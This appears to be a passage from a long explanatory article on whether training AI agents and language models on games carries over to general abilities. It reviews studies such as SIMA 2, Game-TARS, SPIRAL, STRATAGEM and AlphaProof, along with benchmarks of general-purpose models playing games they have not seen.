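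In 2016, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed 24 such studies of schoolchildren. On average, children who had chess lessons gained 0.34 standard deviations more on tests of school subjects and thinking skills than children who did not. That would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 63% of the other group. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations for mathematics and 0.25 for reading.

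Hardly any of the studies that produced these encouraging figures had an *active control group*, in which children spend the same time on another new activity. Most compared chess lessons with ordinary school. Children may do better after any new activity because they enjoy it, get extra attention from an instructor or expect to improve. Without an active control group, researchers can't separate these effects from the effect of chess.

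Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments with both kinds of control group. In the first, with 233 pupils, one group had 25 hours of chess lessons, another learned checkers and a third had no extra lessons. Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in solving mathematical problems. The second experiment replaced checkers with Go and again found no significant difference, but with only 52 pupils it could easily have missed a small difference. A much larger trial, with about 4,000 pupils in 100 English schools, found no benefit to mathematics a year after the chess lessons ended. In 2019, Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined the results of earlier reviews of chess, music, video games and memory training. After they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far-transfer effect was zero.

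A child who learns chess, checkers or Go therefore probably gets no better at mathematics, and the freer game has no visible advantage. Yet people pick up new games quickly, as the volunteers in the Atari study did, so that ability must come mostly from something other than practice at games. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that the games researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues credit years of experience with objects and ideas that games borrow. Someone new to a game already knows that keys open doors. If this is right, an agent is more likely to get good at new games by learning about many different things than by reaching championship level at one game.

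### Training on generated games

In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on a wide variety of games instead of one difficult game. Its XLand software generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, walls and coloured objects, and goals for the players in them. A goal might be to stand near a purple cube, or to hold a yellow ball while staying out of an opponent's sight. The agents in the final round of training played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The software kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for them.

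DeepMind tested the agents on games it had kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents scored at least some points in all the computer-generated test games except a handful that were impossible even for a person. On some difficult new tasks, they improved after 30 minutes of further training, while agents starting from scratch learned nothing in that time.

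DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA, followed in 2023. It played in a larger version of XLand in which objects could combine into new ones, often by rules the player had to discover. AdA got several attempts at each new task. Its network did not change between attempts, but it remembered what had happened, so if one combination failed, it could try another. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over a few attempts at roughly the same pace as human players, though people could solve some tasks that it couldn't. AdA did better when trained on a larger pool of tasks.

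Neither system used a pretrained language model, so their success came from the games alone. Every XLand game has far fewer degrees of freedom than Dota 2, but XLand agents, unlike OpenAI Five, could play games they had never seen. This was an easy test, however, because every new game used the same controls, physics and kinds of object as the training games. It gives no reason to expect that an XLand agent could play *Breakout*.

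DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was trained on a much wider range of tasks. A single network learned 604 of them, including playing Atari games, stacking blocks with a robot arm and describing pictures, mostly by imitating recordings of specialised agents. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks. That shows that one network can learn many skills, but not that those skills help with new tasks. To test this, DeepMind left four tasks out of the training and then trained the network on a limited number of demonstrations of each. The earlier training helped with a simulated robot assembly task but not with the Atari game *Boxing*, probably because *Boxing* looks so different from everything else in Gato's training data. That data included text, but Gato didn't start from an already trained language model.

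### Agents for commercial games

More recent agents play commercial games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind's first such agent, SIMA (2024), carried out short instructions in everyday language, such as "go to the campfire". On average, a version trained on all but one game did nearly as well at the left-out game as an agent trained only on that game. But Luo, Li and colleagues point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that the part of SIMA that processes images had already been trained on pictures from some of the left-out games. Only its result at *Goat Simulator 3* is free of this problem.

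SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, is built on a Gemini model. According to the SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025), DeepMind trained it on seven commercial games and three research environments, first on recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning. At those games it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and came close to experienced human players.

DeepMind tested SIMA 2 on two games that were not in its training. *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, came out in an early version in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained little about it. The other game was *Minecraft*, which has been the subject of an enormous amount of text and video. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA's in each game. In *ASKA*, SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it, while SIMA 2 could recognise a campfire in an unfamiliar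 art style and navigate new menus. In *Minecraft*, SIMA 2 managed 26 of the 50 types of task, compared with two for SIMA.

For comparison, DeepMind recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 32% of a sample of 25 *ASKA* tasks and 19% of 16 *Minecraft* tasks. The SIMA team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching a newcomer's level but warned against reading too much into this, partly because people often failed by running out of time and SIMA 2 by exploring badly. The comparison also leaves out how quickly people improved. DeepMind counted only their first attempts because they learned a game's basics within two or three tasks, while SIMA 2 needed further training to improve.

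SIMA 2 could do some of that training without human demonstrations. In a separate experiment, one Gemini model proposed tasks in *ASKA* and another scored videos of SIMA 2's attempts, which SIMA 2 then learned from. On a fixed set of tasks, its scores rose until they approached those of human players and sometimes exceeded them. Improving through practice is a more useful kind of generality than doing well on the first attempt, though the evidence for it here depends on a Gemini model's scoring.

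All these tasks are small. SIMA 2 gathers berries or builds a campfire when asked, and nobody tested whether it could finish *ASKA*. Togelius and his colleagues propose a much stricter test, according to Popular Science. An agent would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in about the time a person would need.

ByteDance Seed's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that began as a general model of images and text. ByteDance then trained it on about 500 games and more than 20,000 hours of play, along with captions, computer code and recordings of office software. ByteDance tested the agent on four browser games, maps based on the shooting game *Doom* and a simple 3D simulator, none of which were in its training. The agent beat human newcomers at two of the browser games, *Jump-Only* and *Airplane Flying*, and came close at the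 other two. On almost all the *Doom* maps, it beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, the leading general-purpose models of the time.

The results against people are less impressive than they sound, because ByteDance paused the browser games while the model was thinking, and the people played without pauses. In a game that lasts 20 seconds and depends on timing, pausing removes most of the difficulty. ByteDance also reported the model's best result from at least five runs, while the human score was the best from a group of at least four people. The comparison with GPT-5 is fairer, because GPT-5 had the same pauses and the same number of runs.

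### How much came from the language model?

SIMA 2 improved on SIMA in several ways at once, so its lead can't all be due to practice at games. Gemini seems to have been essential for the held-out games, because SIMA mostly lacked knowledge such as what a campfire looks like or that a pickaxe needs wood. But without game training, the small version of Gemini that SIMA 2 is built on succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Gemini apparently supplied much of the knowledge about what to do, and game training taught it to act on that knowledge with a mouse and keyboard.

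DeepMind did not report testing Gemini on *ASKA* without game training, or giving SIMA 2's game training to a network that had never learned language. Those tests could have measured each contribution. Game training did not improve the model at coding, mathematics or science, which is a reason for caution about far transfer. After the training, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science. DeepMind had mixed other material into the training to prevent such losses, and describes them as modest.

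*NitroGen* (2026) better shows what games alone contribute, because its agent takes no language input. The agent learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, and this helped modestly with a new one. After brief training on a game left out of the videos, it completed an average of 10% more tasks than an identical network trained from scratch on the same data from that game, with the same computing power. The largest gain was 52%. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement would raise a success rate from 50% to 55%.

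### Is it variety that helps?

The agents that transfer best trained on many games, but they usually also had more data, larger networks and newer methods, so it is hard to tell how much the variety of games helped. When ByteDance trained Game-TARS on an additional 200 billion tokens (small units of text, images and actions) from other games, its success at *Minecraft* rose from 42% to 65%, and other kinds of data raised it to 72%. This is good evidence that other games helped. But the training data also included *Minecraft*, and ByteDance didn't try adding the same amount of data from a single game, so the gain could have come from the quantity of data as well as its variety.

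*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) kept a small artificial world fixed and changed only how varied the training tasks were, for example in their layouts. Agents trained on more varied tasks transferred better to a second set of tasks. In a test with continuous movements, the score rose from about −0.95 with one training task to −0.5 with 1,000, where 0 means no loss. Variety clearly caused this improvement, but about half of the loss remained, and the worlds were far simpler than a commercial game.

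*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tests transfer to whole new games, using models that learn to predict a game's next frame instead of playing it. The researchers trained some models on more games and others on more recordings of each game, then tested them all on five held-out games. For about the same amount of data, training on a few recordings each of 20 games usually gave more accurate predictions than training on many recordings of fewer games, and using more than two recordings per game added little. Training on more games helped the models learn new ones faster, but even the broadly trained models predicted no more than 3% of frames exactly until they had trained on 1,000 moves of human play in the new games. The exact figures could easily change, because the researchers used only five test games and one training run per setting.

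The largest study of this kind compared 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, more data mainly improved play in the training games, while more variety improved play in new worlds that resembled them but helped little in very different ones. Agents first learned to handle the controls, which helped in almost every world, and later learned about particular worlds, which helped only in those and similar ones. *Game2Player* (2026) fits this pattern. It used two kinds of training data, and recordings with precisely timed key presses helped more than the other kind on games from outside its collection.

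There is fairly good evidence that training on a wider variety of games improves transfer, mostly to games that resemble the training games. There is almost no evidence about the effect of more degrees of freedom, because none of these experiments changed the complexity of the training games while keeping their number and the amount of data the same. A suitable experiment would train one agent on 20 simple games and another on 20 complicated ones, then test both on games unlike either set. The champion Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents can't serve as the second agent, because their networks accept only their own game's inputs.

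## What has game training given to general-purpose models?

Several people who built game-playing programs went on to build language models and took their methods with them, though the networks that won at Go and Dota 2 are not parts of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Laboratories can also train a language model on games after it has learned from text, and some researchers report that this makes it better at maths.

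### From Dota 2 to ChatGPT

A general-purpose model gets its breadth from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet, and often learns from images too. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook takes some understanding of chemistry, which a model can't learn by playing Go.

In a March 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that pretraining and reinforcement learning were the two ideas that had guided the company from the start. OpenAI's first big reinforcement learning project was Dota 2. Sutskever said that the reinforcement learning used for Dota "morphed into reinforcement learning from human feedback", which, combined with the GPT models, produced ChatGPT (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

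In learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes new answers, receives the second network's prediction as its reward, and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. This reward is an estimate of what people like, whereas the reward in Dota 2 came from the game itself.

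The best-documented link between game training and general-purpose models is an algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. OpenAI used it to train its Dota 2 program, then applied it to GPT-2 in 2019 and later to GPT-3. The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman worked on both the algorithm and GPT-3. TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning, introduced him as the algorithm's inventor and interviewed him about tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions.

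The rest of Sutskever's account simplifies the history. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning from human preferences in June 2017, two months before OpenAI's first win at one-against-one Dota 2. They tried it on Atari games and simulated robots. Early work on human feedback therefore did use games, but much simpler ones than Dota 2. The basic idea behind proximal policy optimisation goes back at least to REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm.

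Dota 2 mainly gave OpenAI practice at running reinforcement learning on a huge scale. Szymon Sidor, who worked on the project, says in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that most of the work was engineering to scale up algorithms the team already had. That experience is useful for language models, but a laboratory can tune a model without reinforcement learning. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 to human preferences by adjusting the model directly from pairs of better and worse answers.

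In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the years when everyone applied reinforcement learning to games "a bit of a misstep". At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He thought this was closer to real work, but he now says it was also far too early. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward to learn from. Today's computer-using agents succeed because they start from a language model, which Karpathy thinks had to come first.

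Sutskever said in 2023 that the second stage of training teaches the model no new knowledge and only communicates how it should behave. On his account and Karpathy's, reinforcement learning became useful for general-purpose models only after they had learned that knowledge from text. This fits the weak reading of the argument from games, that the wins show progress in training methods. It counts against the idea that an agent could have become general by progressing through games with more and more degrees of freedom.

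### From look-ahead search to reasoning models

Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Sandholm, drew a different lesson from games, which was that poker and Go programs play much better when they have time to compute before each move. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero would have needed roughly 100,000 times as much training to play as well without searching before each move. When he joined OpenAI in 2023, he said he would try to make the methods he had used in poker and Diplomacy truly general.

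Brown then contributed to o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning, in which it can try an approach, notice an error and start again. OpenAI reported that o1's answers improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. Brown had stated his plan before the model existed, so the link to his poker work was not just drawn in hindsight. But he describes a general principle about computing before acting, and OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training method for outsiders to see how much it draws on the poker work.

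In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave more detail about its reasoning model, R1. It trained R1 on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, using a simplified relative of proximal policy optimisation. It also tried the kind of look-ahead search that AlphaGo used, but reported that this did not work well. A sentence can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and DeepSeek struggled to train a network that could judge half-finished reasoning the way AlphaGo's network judged positions. The reinforcement learning used in game training did carry over to R1, which learned to reason at length without the search.

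Hassabis (2026) makes broader claims for Go in *From games to biology and beyond*. He calls AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, "the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture". He writes that a version of Gemini won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", and that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He doesn't name the techniques, so it is hard to judge how important they are.

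Hassabis also connects Go to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize. He told Fridman, in *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, that AlphaGo and AlphaFold both learn a model of an enormous space of possibilities and use it to guide a search. The programs are similar in that general way, but AlphaFold 2 did not reuse AlphaGo's method. It learned mostly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, and it used neither self-play nor AlphaGo's search.

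David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, thinks too little of it carried over to language models. He and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 essay that models trained to please human judges cannot go far beyond what those judges already know, and that future agents will need to learn mainly from their own experience. Self-play once seemed to offer this kind of learning. In AI Podcast's *How to Build AGI?*, recorded when GPT-2 was still a leading model, Sutskever said he expected self-play to be one of the ideas behind general AI. He liked that OpenAI's Dota program and AlphaZero had both found solutions their makers did not expect.

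By November 2025 he had become more doubtful. He told Patel that self-play had interested him because it turns computing power into training data, but that agents competing as they did in earlier self-play learn only a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation and strategy. He thought self-play was now being used in a different form, where one model is rewarded for finding mistakes in another's work.

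### Why proofs suit the same training

AlphaProof is the clearest example of a game-playing method used outside games. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A line of a proof might split a problem into two cases. Lean either rejects the line or shows what remains to be proved, and the proof is finished when nothing remains.

Like AlphaZero in chess, AlphaProof has positions, legal moves, and a result that can be checked without human judgment. It uses the same combination of network and search, with lines of proof in place of moves, and learns from the proofs that succeed. It differs from AlphaZero in two ways. There are too many possible lines of proof to list, so a language model proposes likely ones. And when a line splits the problem in two, the program has to prove both halves, much as a chess player needs an answer to every reply.

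Maths also lacks an opponent that improves along with the program. A program with a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row, which leaves it no reward to learn from. DeepMind therefore used a language model to turn about a million written problems into tens of millions of Lean statements of varied difficulty. When AlphaProof got stuck on a contest problem, it generated easier and related versions and trained on those.

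At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and another DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof could only prove Lean statements. A year later, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores within the time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary English.

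Hassabis writes that DeepMind has since applied Deep Think, the Gemini mode that reached the gold-medal score, to more complex and open-ended problems in science and engineering.

This approach could have come from fields other than games, since mathematicians and programmers had automatic checkers long before AlphaGo. The Go programs showed convincingly that a network combined with search and a reliable verdict on the result can go beyond human examples. They provide much weaker evidence about work that nobody can check automatically, which is most of the work Karpathy's web agent was meant for.

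### Teaching a language model with three-card poker

Language models can also be trained on games themselves, rather than just with methods borrowed from games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with three very small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker has a three-card deck, one card per player and a single round of betting. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources that they value differently.

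One model played both sides. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move, and at the end of the game it received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then made the text that led to wins, including the reasoning, more likely. The model saw no maths problems during this training. For the smallest model, training took about 25 hours on eight chips.

Training one model to play both sides is difficult because one side may have a built-in advantage. Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the result for each role in each game and subtracted it from the reward. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win as first player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their score on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%.

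Liu and colleagues tested five models on eight sets of questions, six in maths and two covering science and other subjects. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before | After imitating winning games | After self-play | Gain from self-play, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
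| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

A ten-point gain in maths from playing tic-tac-toe and poker is remarkable far transfer. But the three models with large gains are *base models*, which have had little training beyond pretraining. The other two, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained only one or two points. So most of what the models learned from the games seems to be something models also learn from ordinary training after pretraining.

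Results on the games support the same conclusion. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player making random moves won 24.5%. A model that does worse than random play at tic-tac-toe probably has trouble following the rules or stating its move properly. An ordinary instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% across six games, close to the 59.5% averaged by the model trained on three of them.

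### Which habits of reasoning carried over?

To find out what the model had learned, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to search 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions for three patterns. The figures below are for the late stage of training.

| Pattern | Example from a game | Share of games | Share of maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | Folding loses one chip and calling loses two, so fold | 72% | 71% |
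| Pattern recognition | The opponent has bet with a strong card every time | 35% | 45% |
| Expected-value calculation | Multiply each result by its probability and add them up | 78% | 28% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that case-by-case analysis transfers almost completely from games to maths, while expected-value calculation transfers only selectively. The selective transfer is reassuring, because most maths problems don't involve chance and a model that calculated expected values everywhere would be misapplying what it had learned. But similar percentages in games and maths don't prove transfer. Case-by-case analysis is common in written maths, so the model's pretraining data already contained many examples of it. Game training may have made the model use a familiar technique more often without teaching it anything new.

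Liu and colleagues also argue that different games teach different skills. When three models, each trained on a single game, played one another at Pig Dice, a game of chance, the poker model won 91.7% of the time and the negotiation model 1.1%. But all three won at least 97.6% of their Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the gap between them almost disappeared against that opponent.

The evidence for self-play itself is better. Models trained against random opponents did not improve at reasoning. Models trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but improved less on the reasoning tests than models trained by self-play. Throughout training, a self-playing model won 51% or 52% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself, so its opponent never became too easy to beat.

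### Snake, rotation and visual maths

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text, on two tasks. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board. In Rotation, the model sees two pictures of an object and has to decide whether the object has turned 90 or 180 degrees.

During this training, the language model judged one Snake position at a time rather than playing whole games. A separate program played the game and supplied the positions, and the model had to name the best and worst moves in each. For each position, it received one point for a correct answer and a tenth of a point for correct formatting.

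After training on 36,000 examples of each task, the model's average score on three visual maths tests rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. The table compares it with models that other teams trained from the same starting model on maths or other reasoning problems.

| Model | Visual maths | Geometry | Counting and arithmetic with pictured blocks | College subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
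| Trained on Snake and Rotation | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 | 47.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 50.1 | 28.4 | 79.3 | 46.4 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 48.7 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 40.1 |
| OpenVLThinker | 47.8 | 56.4 | 82.4 | 38.5 |

The game-trained model beat the maths-trained MM-Eureka by half a point at visual maths. Its much larger lead in geometry is misleading, because MM-Eureka scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the untrained model had scored 45.6%. A drop that large looks more like a problem with how MM-Eureka gave its answers than with its geometry. The game-trained model improved most on questions about pictures of blocks, but the other three models improved about as much on them. Game training did keep the model's performance on college subjects from falling, while that of two of the other models fell.

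Two controls make the result more convincing. Training on Snake with randomly chosen answers marked as correct raised the overall average by only 0.3 points, so the model needed real information about the game. Training it to imitate correct Snake answers, without reinforcement learning, lowered its visual maths score by 9.7 points.

A third control removed hints from the instructions for Snake. The hints, written by GPT-4o, told the model to treat the game as a maths problem, such as by finding the nearest apple by adding up the horizontal and vertical distances to it. Training on Snake alone raised visual maths from 47.7% to 49.4% with the hints but only to 48.0% without them, so most of that small gain depended on the hints. The gains in geometry and on pictured blocks held up better, at 5 and 25 points without the hints.

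Xie and colleagues also tested the trained model on seven Atari games it had not played in training. Its total score was 2,251, up from 1,253 before training. But 700 of the extra points came from *Ms. Pacman*, because it awards points more freely than the other games. The model did better at five games, no better at *Pong*, and worse at *Breakout*, where its score fell from 9 to 0.

### Rewarding reasoning that isn't about the game

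A model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is no use in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to reward more general reasoning. They trained on the same three games as Liu and colleagues, and had GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of the games. The reward for a game became

game result × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The game result is the win or loss minus the average result for that role. The first score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for abstract, well-structured reasoning that appeals to general principles. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays consistent during the game.

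Suppose a win is worth 0.6. If the model bet because kings usually win, φ and ψ might both be 0, so it learns nothing from the win. If it worked through the cases and compared their expected values, φ might be 0.85 and ψ 0.4, for a reward of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.59.

Feng and colleagues also reran the original method with its published code, a rare check on the earlier result. The table gives averages for Qwen3-4B-Base on the eight tests both teams used.

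| Team | Before training | SPIRAL | STRATAGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 34.0 | 44.5 | |
| Feng and colleagues | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.3 |

The rerun gained 4.4 points, less than half of the original 10.5. On one set of 40 contest problems, the score fell from 50% to 45%. STRATAGEM did clearly better than the rerun, but slightly worse than Liu and colleagues had reported for the simpler method. The teams used different hardware and scored some tests differently, so neither average is necessarily wrong. Still, the simpler method needs more replication before anyone relies on the size of its gain.

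Some of these tests are also very small. STRATAGEM raised the score on a 2024 contest from 10% to 20%, but the contest has only 30 problems, so the model solved six instead of three. Liu and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by averaging 32 attempts at each problem, while STRATAGEM's scores appear to come from single attempts.

GPT-4's role makes it harder to credit the games for the improvement. GPT-4 had learned about good arguments from a vast amount of human reasoning, and its scores passed some of that on to the model being trained. Feng and colleagues checked that two other models and five human judges broadly agreed with GPT-4, so the scores didn't just reflect its quirks. They did not test whether the same scores would have helped as much if the model had been solving crosswords or planning a holiday.

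### Would any reinforcement learning have done as much?

The gains might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the games. Qwen models are especially easy to improve with reinforcement learning. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards, and its score on a standard maths test rose by more than 20 points. Correct rewards raised it by just under 30. Random rewards did little for Llama models, so the training had probably brought out habits that Qwen had already learned in pretraining.

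Random opponents and random answers didn't help in the experiments with games, which rules out the crudest version of this explanation. A milder version is still possible. In these games, a model states its move in the same format that the maths tests require for an answer, and it practises reasoning step by step before committing to a move. Many other tasks would provide that practice. Imitating recorded games gave Qwen3-4B-Base more than half as much improvement as self-play did.

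A fair test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps, one on games, one on maths, and one on checkable puzzles with no opponent. Liu and colleagues made no such comparison. Xie and colleagues came closer, but the maths-trained models in their table came from other teams, who used different data and settings. All three projects also used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and none was close to the leading models of its time. In SPIRAL, the two models that had already received more training gained the least, so a leading model might gain even less.

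SIMA 2, by contrast, lost some of Gemini's ability at coding, maths and science when DeepMind trained it to play commercial games, although those games are far more complex than tic-tac-toe. DeepMind was teaching it to use a keyboard and mouse, partly by imitation, while the smaller projects rewarded written reasoning. The effect on a model's general abilities may depend more on what it has to write while playing than on which game it plays.

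These experiments give no evidence that models learn more from games with more degrees of freedom. Kuhn poker uses three cards and has 12 information sets, while the largest version of two-player hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹. Yet Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 9.4 points from training on Kuhn poker alone, compared with 10.5 from training on all three games, so most of the benefit didn't depend on a game having much freedom. They say it is an open question whether their approach would work in something as complex as *Minecraft*. In Snake, Xie and colleagues got better results by leaving out positions with long snakes, which are harder.

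## How do general-purpose models do at games they have never seen?

Tests on unfamiliar games are older than general-purpose models. In 2005, Michael Genesereth and colleagues at Stanford University began a yearly contest in *general game playing*. Each program received the rules of a new board game or puzzle in a formal language and had a few minutes to prepare. In 2014 another group, including the games researcher Julian Togelius, extended the idea to simple video games with the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI). The 23 programs that Hernández-Orallo compared had entered this contest. In its main track, programs got no written rules but could try out moves in a simulator, so they didn't have to learn how a game worked. Most of the best entrants relied on searching ahead. Newer tests for general-purpose models supply no simulator.

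### A hundred games from the app charts

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, February 2026) proposes measuring general intelligence by how well a system learns the games people design for one another. It would sample games that people enjoy, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gives the most weight to environments with short descriptions, whether or not anyone would want to play them.

The researchers started with about 7,500 games from the charts of Apple's App Store and Steam. They kept popular, highly rated games that a person could play within a few minutes and that needed no special knowledge, which ruled out poker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simplified version of each game, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked. This took about half an hour per game. The set has 100 games, 90 of them private.

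Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes apiece. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also got two minutes of game time. Their harness paused the game every second so that they could look at recent screenshots, update their notes and choose their next actions. With the pauses, many models needed at least 20 minutes per game.

The best model averaged 8.5% of the human median. This is a geometric mean, which low scores pull down sharply, and Ying and colleagues counted anything below 1% as 1%. A model that matched the median person at half the games and scored 1% or less at the other half would average 10%, rather than about 50%. Models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games, and in most of the others they scored 10–30% of the human median. Ying and colleagues also report that the best models scored below 10% of the human average on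 most games.

The models did worst at games that required memory, planning or figuring out how the game worked. They did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games as at fast ones, so slow reactions were not the main problem. All seven models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models would do.

Togelius and his colleagues propose testing whether an agent can win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store without training on them. Their test draws on the same charts but would take much longer, because many of those games last tens of hours. The agent would have to remember what it learned early on and use it much later. It would also play the original games, with their full graphics and controls.

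This test would be hard to set up for two reasons. Most games on the charts have been out for months or years, and a model has probably read guides to them. Examiners could limit the test to games released after a model's training ended, but few of those are on the charts at any one time. Many popular games, such as online shooters, also have no ending, so someone would have to decide what counts as winning.

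### Atari games with the clock stopped

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tests general-purpose models on 20 Atari games. Each run lasts 30 seconds of game time. On each turn, the model receives the rules, the current screen and pictures from a few earlier turns. The game pauses while the model chooses up to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second.

Among the general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best. For 16 of the games, Fu and colleagues could also test a specialised agent trained only on that game. The specialised agents came first in 14 of the 16.

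These models already know about Atari games from the many descriptions online, and the harness gave them the rules anyway, so the results are weak evidence of how well they learn an unfamiliar game. But the results help explain why a model that knows the rules can still play badly. Fu and colleagues asked the models multiple-choice questions about short sequences of frames. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 100% on what a picture showed, but only from 47% to 74% on which way things were moving. In one *Breakout* run, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then moved the paddle right five times.

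An AI judge examined 300 turns and found 106 failures. Motion accounted for 41 of them, and misunderstanding the rules for only one. Sometimes a model described an object's earlier position as its current one. Fu and colleagues took 28 cases in which a model had misjudged where things were and asked again. The answers were wrong in 11 cases when the earlier frames were included, but in only three when the model saw just the current frame. Telling the models to reason for longer didn't reliably raise their scores.

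Newer models are probably better at recognizing motion. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 93% of the motion questions correctly, while the best model that played the games answered 74%. But Fu and colleagues did not have GPT-5.6 Sol play the games.

### Pokémon and Zork

General-purpose models have also finished games that take a person tens of hours. GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions during play. With this harness, a model that started with no notes or hand-made tools reached the early and middle stages of *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald*.

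*FireRed* came out in 2004, and *Zork*, a text adventure played by typing commands such as "open mailbox", dates from the late 1970s. Complete walkthroughs of both are online, so a model may know a puzzle's answer before reaching it. Finishing such a game mainly shows that a model can pursue a goal and keep track of events over thousands of steps. Text adventures test this without pictures or time pressure. According to Hugging Face's *TextQuests*, the abilities they require include planning over a long and growing history and learning by trial and error.

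*Slay the Spire 2*, a card game, is closer to an unseen game because it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, showed the model beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. But much of the strategy was probably familiar, since the model had beaten the first *Slay the Spire*. One success also doesn't show how often the model fails.

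### How ARC-AGI-3 works

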